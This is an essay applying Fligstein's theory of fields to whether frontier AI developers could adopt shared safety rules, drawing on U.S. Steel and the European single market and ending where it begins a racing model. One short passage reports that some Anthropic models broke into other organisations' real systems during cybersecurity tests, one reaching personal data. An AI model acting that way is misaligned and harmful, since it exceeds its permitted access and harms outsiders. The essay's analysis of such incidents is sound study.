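# Shared safety rules in frontier AI: can skilled actors and governments stabilise competition as they have in other industries?

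## How does the theory of fields explain stable competition?

The theory of fields is a sociological account of how competing organisations come to share rules, and how those rules break down. Applied to markets, it starts from the claim that the people who run firms want above all to keep them alive. Unrestrained competition threatens their firms' survival, so they look for ways to compete that will not ruin them. Neil Fligstein's *Markets as Politics* (1996) set out this version of the theory, with the American steel industry as one of its main illustrations.

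Frontier developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The theory plausibly applies to them because they are few, watch one another closely and compete in a market whose rules are still unsettled. But it explains only how competition becomes orderly. Firms can compete peacefully while selling something dangerous, and rules that keep them in business may do little for anyone else.

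### Fields and the positions in them

Fligstein later generalised his account of markets with Doug McAdam, who studies social movements. Their paper *Toward a General Theory of Strategic Action Fields* (2011) defines a field as a social order whose members knowingly interact and share an understanding of what is at stake, who holds power and why, and what the rules are. Membership depends mostly on whom the members regard as their rivals and peers. The roughly 2,500 four-year colleges and universities in the United States do not ordinarily form one field, because each competes with the smaller group it compares itself with. If Congress threatened the tax status of all of them, they would become a single field for as long as the fight lasted.

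Organisations can share an understanding of a field's rules without thinking them fair. The rules tend to reflect the interests of the dominant organisations, called incumbents. Weaker organisations, called challengers, can usually describe an arrangement that would suit them better, but most of the time they conform because a failed revolt would invite retaliation. Organisations that enter from outside, called invaders, are more dangerous to incumbents than challengers are because they have no stake in the field's conventions.

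Many fields also have a governance unit, a body inside the field that oversees compliance with the field's rules. Trade associations are the usual example in business, and universities have accrediting bodies. A government regulator does not count as a governance unit in this theory, because it is outside the field and has legal authority over it.

### What makes a market unstable

Fligstein names two sources of instability. Firms tend to undercut one another's prices, and each firm is itself a coalition that can fall apart.

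*The Social Order of Markets* (Beckert, 2007) points out that in the textbook case of perfect competition, price-cutting continues until no profit remains, which also removes the reason to produce. Sellers therefore always have an interest in some protection from competition, even though a market cannot exist without it.

Less obviously, groups of managers inside the firm disagree about how to meet the competition, and each claims to have the answer. A finance department may want to buy and sell whole divisions, while a marketing department wants to carry a full line of goods. The group that wins gets to design and run the company. A workable way of dealing with rival firms also strengthens the managers who proposed it.

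Fligstein calls such a solution a conception of control, a shared understanding among firms of how to compete without ruining one another. It covers which tactics are acceptable, how a firm should organise itself and which firms rank above which. Well-known tactics include forming cartels, limiting production, licensing patents to one another, buying suppliers or rivals, expanding into other products and asking governments for protective regulation. Managers use the broader conception of control to interpret a competitor's use of these tactics. Without it, they might not know whether a rival's new factory was routine growth or the start of a price war.

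Fligstein assumes that managers seek survival because they cannot know, even afterwards, which course would have earned the most. They find something that seems to work and keep doing it. He allows that they may not find it. Restaurants and barber shops, for example, have never become stable markets, although a restaurant owner may still try to escape price competition by cooking something that nearby restaurants do not. He expects the rate at which firms fail to settle at a lower level if a conception of control emerges, and to stay relatively high otherwise.

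### Four institutions and three phases

Besides a conception of control, Fligstein thinks a modern market needs three other institutions. Property rights determine who has a claim on a firm's profits. Governance structures are a society's general rules about how firms may compete, cooperate and organise themselves. They include antitrust statutes and the habits that consultants and professional associations spread between companies. (They differ from "governance units", which are organisations inside one field.) Rules of exchange set who may trade with whom and on what terms, including shipping, billing, insurance and contract enforcement.

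Only the conception of control is specific to each market. Governments supply or enforce most of the rest for the whole economy, so a new industry in a rich country begins with the other three largely in place. AI developers already have company law and enforceable contracts, so to stabilise competition they mainly need a shared view of how to compete.

Markets pass through emergence, stability and crisis. During emergence, nobody knows who the incumbents will be. Managers in different firms promote different views of how the market should work. Fligstein compares this to a social movement, in which success depends on resources, allies, officials willing to negotiate and an identity that many groups can accept. In a stable market, everyone knows who ranks where. Incumbents watch one another and mostly ignore challengers. They still try to take one another's customers, but they avoid confrontations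 that might ruin them all. A crisis begins when incumbents start to fail, and they usually respond by doing more of what worked before.

Fligstein and McAdam add that settlement is a matter of degree, and they think a field can stay in open conflict for decades. They also expect the starting distribution of resources to shape the kind of order that emerges. An organisation far richer than the rest can impose a hierarchy, but if several are roughly equal, they have to form a coalition to create order. The steel industry, described below, had one firm far larger than the rest, so it is less informative about fields with several comparable leaders, which would need a different route to order.

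### The propositions that matter for a test

*Markets as Politics* contains sixteen numbered propositions. Four of them bear directly on whether AI developers could settle on shared rules.

Proposition 5 is that in a new market the largest firms are most likely to create a conception of control and a coalition to support it. They can offer more to those who cooperate and do more damage to those who refuse. It would count against the proposition if a small firm or an outside body wrote the rules and the large firms then adopted them.

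Proposition 7 is that states can thwart efforts to stabilise competition, on purpose or by accident. They sometimes prohibit an arrangement openly, but Fligstein thinks regulation more often shifts the balance from one way of competing to another, as in banking, telecommunications and medicines. Managers generally avoid arrangements they believe to be illegal, so much of the law's effect is to deter schemes before anyone tries them, which is hard to measure.

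According to Proposition 9, conceptions of control in new markets come from nearby markets, particularly when firms from those markets move in. Established companies like to enter new markets because they face no entrenched interests there, and they bring their habits with them. Fligstein therefore expected biotechnology to come to resemble the drug industry. For AI, the obvious nearby markets are software and cloud computing.

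Proposition 14 is that upheaval in an established market comes from outside it, through invasion, economic crisis or political intervention. Fligstein's example is large American companies in the 1980s. Managers of diversified companies had kept debt low and held on to their divisions through a decade of inflation and poor share prices. Institutional investors from the neighbouring financial services industry then forced them to sell divisions, take on debt and run their companies for shareholders.

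This last proposition is the hardest to refute, because "outside" covers wars, recessions, foreign competitors, shifts in demand and every act of government, so most upheavals would count. A counterexample would be an order that decayed through its own workings, without an outside shock. Fligstein also qualifies the idea of upheaval in *The Sociology of Markets*, writing that crises often reconfigure a market without transforming it, because incumbents use whatever power they have, including their influence on government, to keep their positions. He cites the financial crisis of 2007–2009, which ended with five large banks in a commanding position.

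### How U.S. Steel brought order to its industry

Nineteenth-century American steelmakers depended on railways and builders, whose orders rose and fell sharply, and steel prices moved with them. The swings did great damage because the owners had already sunk their money in furnaces and mills. An owner often loses less by selling steel at a low price than by leaving a mill idle. When orders fall, every owner therefore has a reason to cut prices, and the cuts can continue long after prices have stopped covering the cost of the plant.

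The simplest remedy was to agree on prices, but the Sherman Act of 1890, the main American antitrust statute, prohibited such agreements. Steelmakers formed pools anyway. *The Gary Dinners and the Meaning of Concerted Action* (Page, 2009) uses the record of a later trial to describe how the pools worked. Members sent detailed monthly reports of their operations to a commissioner, who circulated the figures. Each member also posted a bond, which it could lose if it broke its production quota or didn't keep to the agreed price.

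Mergers could achieve the same end with less legal risk. In 1901 financiers and steel executives created the United States Steel Corporation, which combined about 180 formerly independent companies. By Fligstein's figures, it had more than 65 percent of the steel market and 75 percent of the industry's iron ore reserves. Its chairman, Elbert Gary, won a brief struggle for control against its first president, Charles Schwab, who later ran the rival Bethlehem Steel. Gary thought that slashing prices to win business did not pay, and his view became company policy, which illustrates the internal side of Fligstein's theory.

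Size alone did not bring stability, and demand still fluctuated. If U.S. Steel cut prices until its rivals collapsed, it could expect an antitrust suit, but if it did nothing, they would undercut it and its enormous investment would lose value. In 1904 Gary ordered the company's subsidiaries out of the pools. U.S. Steel instead published its prices and production schedules and reduced its own output when competitors became aggressive. In Fligstein's account, it also pressed others to follow its prices by threatening to use its control of raw materials and its huge capacity against them.

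In November 1907, during a financial panic, Gary also invited executives representing 90 percent of American iron and steel production to dinner at the Waldorf Astoria in New York. The guests set up committees for each line of product, where members took turns stating the price they intended to charge. They made no promises, because Gary believed that only an exchange of promises was illegal. Page quotes a manager from one of U.S. Steel's own subsidiaries who agreed under questioning that he had relied on the others' statements out of faith and hope, which he said was "mostly hope."

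By mid-1908 some of the smaller producers were selling below the announced prices. U.S. Steel kept to them until February 1909, when Gary told a meeting of manufacturers that many small firms were determined "to keep their mills running full regardless of the price" and that his company would now set its prices independently. Prices fell, and most of the new business went to U.S. Steel. In October the manufacturers held another dinner, where they gave Gary a loving cup and one speaker thanked him for advice that had "made us a great deal of money". According to evidence the government later offered, U.S. Steel's finance committee recommended higher prices the next month, and its largest subsidiary raised its prices for structural steel, plates and bars to roughly their level before the fall.

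In 1911 the government sued to dissolve U.S. Steel. The Supreme Court ruled for the company by four votes to three in *United States v. United States Steel Corporation* (1920). The majority wrote that "the law does not make mere size an offence" and that competitors' choice to follow a company's prices did not prove an unlawful restraint. It treated the pools and dinners as possible violations that had ended before the suit began. Fligstein reads the ruling as the moment when the state ratified U.S. Steel's conception of control. That seems right for the published prices and the large integrated company, neither of which depended on meetings, but the Court did not endorse the dinners.

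Fligstein's account depends on U.S. Steel having threatened its competitors, but the U.S. Supreme Court accepted the trial judges' finding that the company had not coerced them. The Court saw the dinners as a sign of weakness, since a company able to dictate prices would not have needed to persuade anyone. Page finds this reasoning dubious, because even a dominant firm gains when smaller ones agree to hold their prices. The general price cut of 1909 supports Fligstein more than the Court, because it could put pressure on every rival at once without singling any out. Gary had a more innocent explanation for the cut: he had grown tired of being the only one selling at the advertised price. The competitors who testified that nobody had forced them were firms that had prospered under the arrangement.

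### How long the order lasted and whom it served

Fligstein dates the period of stable steel prices from 1904 to the depression of 1929, and says the industry's structure lasted until the 1960s. Prices did break in 1909, and there was another round of cuts in 1911, but the order was still durable. Scherrer, Campbell and colleagues (2010) call the industry a prototypical oligopoly whose leaders took pride in having overcome the chaos of competitive markets. They contrast its generations of stable prices with later rebates of more than 25 percent off the list price. Imports contributed greatly to the change, rising from about 7 percent of the American market in 1964 to nearly 17 percent in 1968, which fits Proposition 14 well.

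U.S. Steel benefited less from this order than one might expect. *Losing to Win* (McCraw and Reinhardt, 1989) puts its share of the American market at two-thirds in 1901 and one-third by the 1930s. The trial judges found that its share of domestic business fell from 50.1 to 40.9 percent over its first ten years, and eight competitors grew faster than it did. Stable prices were a large part of the reason, because while U.S. Steel kept to its list prices, smaller firms could charge slightly less and take its customers. In 1911 Gary told government investigators that the presidents of his own subsidiaries had sharply criticised him for building up their competitors.

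Gary accepted the loss. He told his biographer that he aimed for about half of most markets because the politician William Jennings Bryan had proposed that figure as a legal limit. McCraw and Reinhardt argue that Gary's wish for stable prices, his fear of litigation and the company's organisational weaknesses kept it from pursuing profit in the way economic theory assumes. This is good evidence for Fligstein's view that managers put survival first, though it comes from a single company with an unusually cautious chairman.

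The decline in market share is harder to fit to Proposition 14, because it came from inside the order. Fligstein does allow for firms to change places while their way of competing stays the same, which fairly describes steel before the imports arrived. But this means that a firm can create rules that last for decades and still lose its dominance under them.

Beckert asks whom cooperation in markets benefits, and in steel the answer is fairly clear. Producers gained at buyers' expense, and the smaller producers perhaps gained most. Gary reminded his guests in 1911 that by comparing notes they had stopped customers from bargaining prices down with false reports of what other mills were charging. Under a system called Pittsburgh-plus, buyers also paid freight as if their steel had come from Pittsburgh, wherever the mill was. The dinners dealt with prices, output and the state of trade, and an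 arrangement of that kind could last half a century without making mills or bridges any safer.

### The least a government must do

According to Fligstein, a conception of control needs the state to ratify it, help create it, or at least not oppose it. He makes an exception for illegal markets, where participants build their understandings in reaction to the state. This requirement constrains lawful firms, because a court or ministry can undo an arrangement even if every company in the industry supports it.

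In steel, the American government moved between these positions. During the panic of 1907, U.S. Steel wanted to buy a major rival, the Tennessee Coal and Iron Company. Gary took the plan to President Theodore Roosevelt, who said he felt no public duty to object. Four years later, the Attorney General sued to break up U.S. Steel. The Court cited Roosevelt's approval as assurance that the purchase had been legal. It also gave weight to the ten years without a suit, during which the company had spent many millions and the public had bought its shares, so the government's toleration had in effect become an argument for ratification. Fligstein reports that after the ruling, industries dominated by a few large firms formed across metal-making and petroleum during the mergers of the 1920s.

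A government can also actively steer companies. Fligstein describes how Japanese officials after the Second World War directed the keiretsu, families of companies linked by shared ownership, into new markets. That system later withstood American pressure to open it up and the downturn of the early 1990s, partly because its managers had the political connections to resist reform.

Fligstein and McAdam describe the state as a dense collection of fields that can conflict with one another. In steel, for example, a president, an attorney general and a divided court each took a different view. An industry that has one agency's approval may still face opposition from others.

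### Why governance units usually protect incumbents

Firms that have settled on rules often set up a body to maintain them, which Fligstein and McAdam call a governance unit. They write that nearly all governance units bear the imprint of the most powerful incumbents. Whatever their founders say in public, these bodies generally exist to protect the incumbents' interests rather than to act as neutral referees.

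In the theory of fields, incumbents have the most influence over the rules, so even an official who enforces those rules evenly and honestly will tend to preserve the incumbents' position. Government licensing and other certification of organisations in the field reinforce this by building ties between officials and the leading firms, and in a crisis those officials are likely to defend the existing arrangement. Challengers could object, but they also depend on that arrangement and would suffer badly if an attack on it failed.

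Steel had a body of this kind in the American Iron and Steel Institute, which Gary sponsored while the dinners were still going on and led as president for many years. At its first official meeting, in October 1910, he described it as a place for steelmakers to exchange information on business and ethics. Page explains that ethics here included keeping to announced prices and giving no secret discounts. The institute's first concern was the "maintenance of stable conditions".

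Fligstein and McAdam illustrate their generalisation with a few examples, among them trade associations, university accreditors and the internal affairs divisions of police departments. They do not count cases, so "nearly all" is a judgement. The steel institute's history also suggests a refinement. The institute upheld a pricing rule that U.S. Steel had made, yet smaller firms gained ground under that rule year after year. A governance unit may be better at protecting the incumbents' rules than at protecting any one incumbent's market share. Fligstein and McAdam also note that powerful outsiders, most often state officials, may restructure a governance unit as a condition of helping to restore order after a crisis.

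## What do skilled actors add, and can the claim be tested?

U.S. Steel was large enough to do its rivals great harm, yet Elbert Gary still spent years persuading them. Fligstein would call this social skill, which he defines in *Social Skill and the Theory of Fields* (2001) as the ability to induce cooperation in others. He thinks it matters most when a field is new or in crisis, because existing rules and resources do not yet settle who will do what. It may matter much less in a stable field, where rules and resources favour the dominant organisations.

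The idea of a skilled actor comes from symbolic interactionism, a school of sociology that studies how people form their sense of self through dealing with others. A skilled actor works out how other people understand their own interests and identities, then describes the situation so that cooperating makes sense to them. Leaders have to persuade their own members as well as rival organisations, often with the same story. Everyone has some of this ability, and Fligstein claims only that some people have more of it and that a senior position does not guarantee it.

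Fligstein also makes a claim about motive that is harder to believe. In *Fields, Power, and Social Skill* (Fligstein, 2008), which he first presented in 1997, he wrote that skilled actors tend to be "both goalless and selfless". The 2001 article makes a milder claim, that skilled actors get their satisfaction from bringing about cooperation, usually benefit materially too, and do not hold to fixed goals. Even this seems too strong for some of the people he uses as examples, who wanted something fairly definite and were flexible about how to get it.

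### The main tactics

Fligstein takes his list of tactics from other scholars. The historical episodes in his article illustrate most of these tactics, though he does not pair each one with a case.

Agenda setting means getting others to accept the terms of a discussion, usually before they meet. Wealthy Bostonians founded an art museum in the late nineteenth century to educate the public, and it often showed reproductions. A group led by the art historian Edward Robinson argued that a museum was for the appreciation of beauty and should show only original works of the highest quality. Once donors accepted that purpose, few arguments for reproductions remained. The new purpose also flattered the donors, who came to see themselves as enlightened patrons of high culture.

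A broker presents himself as a mediator, or promotes a settlement as the way to keep the peace. Alfred Sloan, who became president of General Motors in the 1920s, found that the heads of its five product divisions distrusted one another and would not share information. Each feared being blamed for failures outside his control. Sloan gave them full charge of their own divisions, and in return they accepted central financial controls, which he used to judge their results. Other large companies later copied the arrangement.

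Skilled actors also keep their goals flexible, because people who suspect a selfish plan can organise against it. During the Depression, President Franklin Roosevelt brought outsiders into government and was willing to try many remedies. Marriner Eccles, his appointee at the Federal Reserve, promoted deficit spending. Roosevelt was sceptical but, according to Fligstein, came to support the policy because it held together a coalition of voters with very different interests.

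To build a bandwagon, a leader wins over enough groups that the rest follow, usually by offering an identity that each group can attach its own aims to. In the American civil rights movement, church leaders and activists such as James Lawson and Clara Luper developed a philosophy of non-violent protest that fitted Christian values and made participants think well of themselves. The existing network of churches supplied organisation and young recruits.

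Outliers are the groups that are hardest to bring in. Drawing on research about the Medici family of Florence, Fligstein advises leaders to include as many of them as possible, ideally by becoming their main source of information. He advises isolating only the most disruptive, who generally stay disorganised. Britain was both included and isolated in the negotiations over the European single market.

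### Imposed order and negotiated order

Even an order that the strongest organisations impose, as in steel, takes some skill. Fligstein points out that weaker organisations have to be convinced that an order in which they do badly is better than none.

Coalitions depend much more on skill. People he calls institutional entrepreneurs, a term he takes from the sociologist Paul DiMaggio, bring groups together under a new shared identity, which may change how the members see their own interests. No single group could have forced the outcome, and it may not match what anyone wanted at the start.

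When a dominant firm imposes an order, its resources explain most of the result, so evidence about skill has to come mainly from coalitions.

### Jacques Delors and the European single market

*Social Skill and Institutional Theory* (Fligstein, 1997) uses Jacques Delors as its example of an institutional entrepreneur. Delors became president of the European Commission in January 1985. The Commission proposed laws for the European Economic Community (EEC), the forerunner of the European Union. The member states had already abolished tariffs among themselves, but other trade barriers remained. *International cooperation and institutional choice* lists border controls, national standards, industrial subsidies and governments' habit of buying from domestic firms, and notes that such barriers had proved politically intractable elsewhere.

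The deadlock came largely from a voting rule. As Ballor explains in *Market Making as Crisis Management*, the EEC's founding treaty required unanimity for harmonising national laws, so any government could block a measure, and only a handful passed each year. Meanwhile, growth across the EEC had fallen to 0.6 percent in 1981. By Delors's count, his predecessor, Gaston Thorn, submitted about fifteen plans for deepening the market, and the governments adopted none of them.

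In the autumn of 1984, before taking office, Delors toured the national capitals with four proposals: a common defence, a monetary union, reform of the EEC's institutions and completion of the internal market. He had worked in central banking and thought a single currency would do the most good. Only the internal market had every government's support, so he chose that and hoped the rest could be built on it.

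Delors presented the single market as finishing something the governments had promised in 1957, and as Europe's answer to American and Japanese competition. He also set a deadline of the end of 1992. In his first weeks in office he told the European Parliament that the argument was no longer about what had to be done, only about how to do it. This was a fairly pure case of agenda setting. By June his colleague Arthur Cockfield had produced a White Paper with 279 measures for removing the remaining barriers.

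The supporters had different reasons for joining. The British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, favoured freer markets and wanted to limit Delors's other ambitions. She insisted that her nominee, Cockfield, be put in charge of the internal market. Delors agreed and also made him a vice-president. Large manufacturers wanted a home market big enough to let them compete globally. Wisse Dekker, chairman of the Dutch electronics company Philips, had proposed a similar plan in 1984. Some commissioners on the left thought the market was worth having only if it led to more equal and humane development.

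Delors and Thatcher disagreed about what the project was. According to The American Prospect's *Can European Social Market Survive 1992* (1991), Delors saw it as a first major step towards political confederation, while Thatcher saw it as a way to free markets from regulation by national governments. They could both back the same 279 measures because the measures did not settle that question.

Fligstein and Mara-Drita (1993) point out in *How to make a market* that a single market would require states to surrender power over their own economic boundaries. The heads of government nevertheless accepted the White Paper at Milan in June 1985. The Single European Act, which took effect in 1987, replaced unanimity with qualified majority voting for much of the legislation, and Ballor reports that harmonisation sped up from 1988.

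### Would it have happened without him?

Rational choice theorists expect the interests, resources and rules that the parties start with to determine which institutions emerge, so it should matter little who leads the negotiations. *Negotiating the Single European Act* (1991), by the political scientist Andrew Moravcsik, offers roughly this kind of explanation. Moravcsik credited the Act to bargains among Britain, France and Germany, and denied that an alliance of the Commission, the European Parliament and business had produced it. The bargains were possible because the three governments' economic policies converged after France changed course in 1983, and because France and Germany gained leverage by threatening to create a "two-track" Europe that would leave Britain out.

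Moravcsik later generalised the argument in *A New Statecraft?*, concluding that entrepreneurship by international officials is "generally redundant or futile" because governments can almost always do the job themselves. The rare successes came when officials helped groups organise within countries or across borders. The historian Alan Milward was less dismissive of individuals, but he wrote in *Delors Agonistes* that Thatcher could claim as much credit for the Act as Delors.

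The order of events gives Moravcsik some support. Ballor notes that the German and Italian foreign ministers called in 1981 for the common market to be completed, and that the heads of government listed this among their aims in 1983. Delors then picked the one project on which everybody already agreed, so he may have mostly found an existing agreement rather than created one.

But governments had wanted an internal market for years without getting it. Fligstein argues that rational choice explanations make the outcome look inevitable because they assume from the start that the negotiations themselves had no effect. The same governments might have settled for a few dozen measures and no deadline. Their interests probably explain why a deal was possible in 1985. Delors more likely shaped its scope and speed, and got Thatcher to treat the project as partly her own.

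### Is skill just another word for success?

If Delors counts as skilled because the governments agreed, his skill cannot explain why they agreed. This is the main objection to the theory, and Fligstein left himself open to it by using only examples in which entrepreneurs were pivotal, all of which ended in success.

Fligstein's list of tactics makes the claim even harder to test. A skilled actor may demand more than he expects to get or take whatever is on offer. He may lead openly or let others think the idea was theirs, and he may include awkward groups or isolate them. Almost any successful leader's conduct would fit this list. Fligstein also observes that skilled actors try many things, most of which fail, and that people afterwards remember the successes, so someone who was merely persistent could also earn a reputation for skill.

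He concedes that his propositions are not causal and that he is offering conceptual tools, not testable hypotheses. He also says that skill can fail. Where nobody has enough resources and no common frame is possible, "all of the social skill in the world may fail to produce order." Even when a frame wins, the resources of the groups behind it may be enough to explain why. His account therefore separates skill from success, but a defender can still attribute every success to skill and every failure to bad conditions.

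Goldstone and Useem (2012), in *Putting Values and Institutions Back into the Theory of Strategic Action Fields*, make a similar criticism of the later version of the theory. They call its propositions too vague to test, since a phrase like "actions of the state" could cover almost anything. They want theorists to name observable events and then look for them in the record. For example, they found in their own research on prisons that riots occur where wardens, staff and state officials disagree about the rules and stop cooperating, and not simply where prisoners are well organised. Researchers can check that finding against the history of particular prisons.

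Goldstone and Useem also dispute the theory's account of who starts change. Fligstein expects incumbents to defend the existing rules and challengers or invaders to introduce new frames, but Goldstone and Useem think incumbents start change more often than challengers do. They cite Mikhail Gorbachev, who began reforming the Soviet Union before any challenger had much effect. If they are right, it is unsurprising that the leading AI companies' executives are campaigning for shared rules in 2026.

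They also do not accept that governance units generally serve incumbents. They argue that in fields with democratic rules, the majority and the privileged fight over who controls these units. The units also need members with suitable values. University accreditation, for example, relies on volunteers who are willing to hold other institutions to a standard, and a persuasive founder could not make it work without them. This correction is useful, but their charge that the theory neglects identity and values entirely does not fit Fligstein's 2001 article, where identity is central.

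Fligstein and McAdam argued for a "more empirically driven conception" of theory in *The Field of Theory*, their reply to another critic, Stephan Fuchs. That conception is open to evidence in general, but it doesn't specify which evidence would count against them.

### Five observable tests

One way round the problem is to fix the observations before looking at a case. Five of them, taken together, would support the claim that skilled actors stabilised a field:

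1. Identifiable people or organisations write a common frame, meaning a shared account of the problem and of what members should do about it. The frame must be on record before others take it up.
2. Rivals adopt it by changing their own rules or conduct. Praise for it is not enough.
3. They keep to it when breaking it would pay. This requires an occasion on which some member could have gained by defecting.
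4. The state ratifies the arrangement or at least tolerates it.
5. Comparable attempts with similar resources but less skill fail. To avoid circularity, one has to judge skill from what people did beforehand, such as whether they found out what others wanted and changed their plans to suit.

If a dominant firm imposed order by threats, the case could still pass every test except the comparison with failed attempts, so only that comparison gives direct evidence about skill. A price-fixing cartel with a persuasive chairman could pass all five tests, because none of them measures safety.

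The single market fits the authorship and adoption conditions well, although Dekker and others share the credit for the frame. It is a poor case for the other conditions because the rivals were governments, so the state's consent and the rivals' adoption were the same event. Once the Act was in force, its rules also legally bound those governments, so their compliance is weaker evidence of a shared understanding.

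The obvious comparison is with Thorn, who held the same office under the same unanimity rule and failed, while Delors toured the capitals, listened and gave up his preferred project. But the count of fifteen failed plans comes from Delors, who was not a neutral source. Delors also started from a better position, because France changed its policy halfway through Thorn's term and the threats to leave Britain out came near its end. Thorn's vice-president, Étienne Davignon, also complicates the comparison. Ballor describes him as charismatic and unusually well connected in business, and he helped bring large companies into European policymaking, but the deadlock continued after he left office.

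## Is competition between frontier AI developers destructive?

Managers in Fligstein's theory look for shared rules because competition could put their firms out of business. People who want shared rules for AI usually worry instead that competition will make developers careless. Competition could have either effect without the other.

Competition is destructive when it threatens the survival of the competing firms. American steelmakers in the 1890s, for example, were ruining one another with price cuts, whether or not their mills were safe. In a safety race, developers gain time or market share by spending less on safety, and much of the harm falls on other people. Two very profitable AI companies could race this way for years without either coming close to bankruptcy.

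### Why the theory predicts rules in only one case

A manager who expects a price war to bankrupt his company has a selfish reason to seek a truce, and so do his rivals. Fligstein's theory depends on that motive. He thinks too much competition often caused the large crises that changed how American corporations organised themselves.

In a safety race, the developers may all prosper while people outside the industry bear the risk, so the theory gives no particular reason to expect a truce. Developers might still want one because an accident at one company could lead to lawsuits and strict regulation for all of them. A company that already spends heavily on safety would also like its rivals to have the same costs, and some executives may care about the outcome for its own sake.

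Much of the harm from an AI incident could fall on people outside the company responsible. Anthropic told prospective investors that a catastrophic incident might exceed what the whole insurance industry could cover, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so victims would bear the rest, and the company has too little reason to prevent that part of the loss. Small harms to outsiders have already occurred. Anthropic disclosed that four of its models broke into other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity tests, and that one reached an individual's personal information, according to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*.

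The two kinds of rivalry overlap in the extreme case, because a catastrophe for humanity would destroy the developers too. But managers may find an uncertain catastrophe less pressing than a rival's next release.

### What the developers' accounts show

The best financial evidence comes from the prospectus for Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026, because American securities law makes a company liable for false statements in its prospectus. OpenAI is still private, so its figures come from press reports based on what it told investors and on unnamed people who know its finances.

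Anthropic's revenue reached $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times the figure a year earlier, but it still made an operating loss of $567 million (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). The company mainly blamed the high price of computing power under short-term contracts. It also recorded $2 billion in charges for matching its employees' donations to charity. Without those charges and stock-based pay, it would have made a profit of 15 percent of revenue.

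Anthropic has also committed to spending $895.4 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, but only $70 billion is due within twelve months, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). The company is not about to run out of money, since it had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit at the end of September and then raised more than $100 billion in its share sale.

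OpenAI is in a weaker position. It spent $34 billion in 2025 and took in $13 billion in revenue, according to Stan (2026) in *OpenAI spent $34bn last year as it lines up for an IPO*. It expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, about 80 percent more than it had forecast, and another $40 billion in 2027, according to Dina (2026) in *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’*. It has also had to give investors more time to join a funding round that it had already scaled back. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s Annualized Revenue Holds at About $50 Billion Through November* (2026) reports that annualized revenue was about $50 billion at the end of November, no higher than two months before, and that quarterly performance was nearly 20 percent below the company's own projections.

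| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue, third quarter of 2026 | $17 billion | about $10 billion |
| Operating loss, same quarter | $567 million | $10.9 billion or $13.5 billion |
| Source of these figures | securities filing | press reports |

The lower of the two figures for OpenAI's loss, cited in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026), comes from the Wall Street Journal. The higher one comes from the Financial Times and includes stock-based pay. The lower figure is probably an adjusted loss that excludes this pay, since *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) refers to adjusted losses.

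Computing contracts can be a fixed cost, like the steelmakers' furnaces. Mills reports that some of Anthropic's contracts require minimum payments whatever the demand, while its customers can reduce their usage fairly quickly. Missing certain payments could also put the company in default on other agreements. If demand fell, a developer would still owe the money, so it would have the same reason as a steelmaker with an idle mill to cut prices. In 2026, however, Anthropic made a loss largely because it had too little computing power and paid a premium for more.

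### Prices, rankings and exits

Anthropic disclosed that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, so the cuts offset roughly a tenth of the gain from extra usage. Nolan suggests competitors' price cuts may be responsible, and cheap open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, probably add to the pressure to cut prices. But falling prices ruin sellers only when costs fall more slowly. Anthropic's adjusted profit rose slightly in the same quarter, which doesn't look like a price war.

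The companies' ranking is much less settled than their prices. Anthropic was once the underdog, but a funding round in May 2026 valued it above OpenAI for the first time, at $965 billion, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Files Confidentially for IPO in Race With OpenAI* (2026). Within days, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) warned that this lead "could be fleeting", partly because Google planned to raise $80 billion for its own AI expansion. Anthropic's growth did slow over the summer, which the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz attributes partly to a period when its models were weaker relative to OpenAI's, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). If he is right, customers move quickly when a developer falls behind, and even a short delay is expensive.

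Few frontier developers have disappeared. SpaceX now owns Elon Musk's xAI, and Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection AI, an earlier contender, in 2024. Both cases look more like absorption by a richer company than bankruptcy. Fligstein points out that a diversified company can leave a failed market without endangering the rest of its business. Google is roughly in this position, but OpenAI and Anthropic have no comparable business to fall back on.

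Competition could therefore become destructive, most plausibly for OpenAI, but so far no leading developer has failed because of it. Unlike in steel, the danger comes from the enormous sums developers are spending to keep up with one another, and a minimum standard for safety testing would not reduce their computing bills. Even if developers feared for their survival, they might seek mergers, subsidies or government protection before safety rules. An agreement to slow the development of more capable models, however, might reduce both the risk and the spending.

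### Evidence that rivalry weakens safety

Anthropic acknowledges competitive pressure. It told investors that its success depends largely on having the best models, and that capabilities may advance faster than its ability to develop safety measures for them. Such warnings are weak evidence of how a company behaves, because companies list risks broadly to protect themselves from lawsuits.

In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic would accept evaluators working inside the company even if no other developer did, but would limit the pace of development only if the whole industry did. He adds that the company expects to lose to its rivals unless its models can take over much of the work of improving AI. A company in that position can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still refuse to do so before its rivals.

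Most evidence about particular decisions comes from anonymous accounts. In April 2025 the Financial Times, citing eight people familiar with the testing, reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to test new models for dangers, down from months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient, which could be true, since fewer days do not always mean less testing.

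Later that year a rival's release did affect OpenAI's timetable. Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, and within two weeks Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December. The Verge, citing unnamed sources, had reported that the company originally planned to release it later that month. This is fairly good evidence of racing, but it does not show that OpenAI skipped any safety tests. The role of competition in developers' published safety frameworks is better documented. OpenAI's 2025 framework lets it relax its safeguards if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable ones.

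The evidence that competition erodes safety is therefore suggestive, and it concerns developers' incentives more than their conduct. Showing that rivalry reduced safety would require records of what a developer planned to test, what it dropped and why, which developers mostly do not publish.

### A model of the race

Theory can at least show when such incentives would be strong. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety rival teams would give up to build the first true AI.

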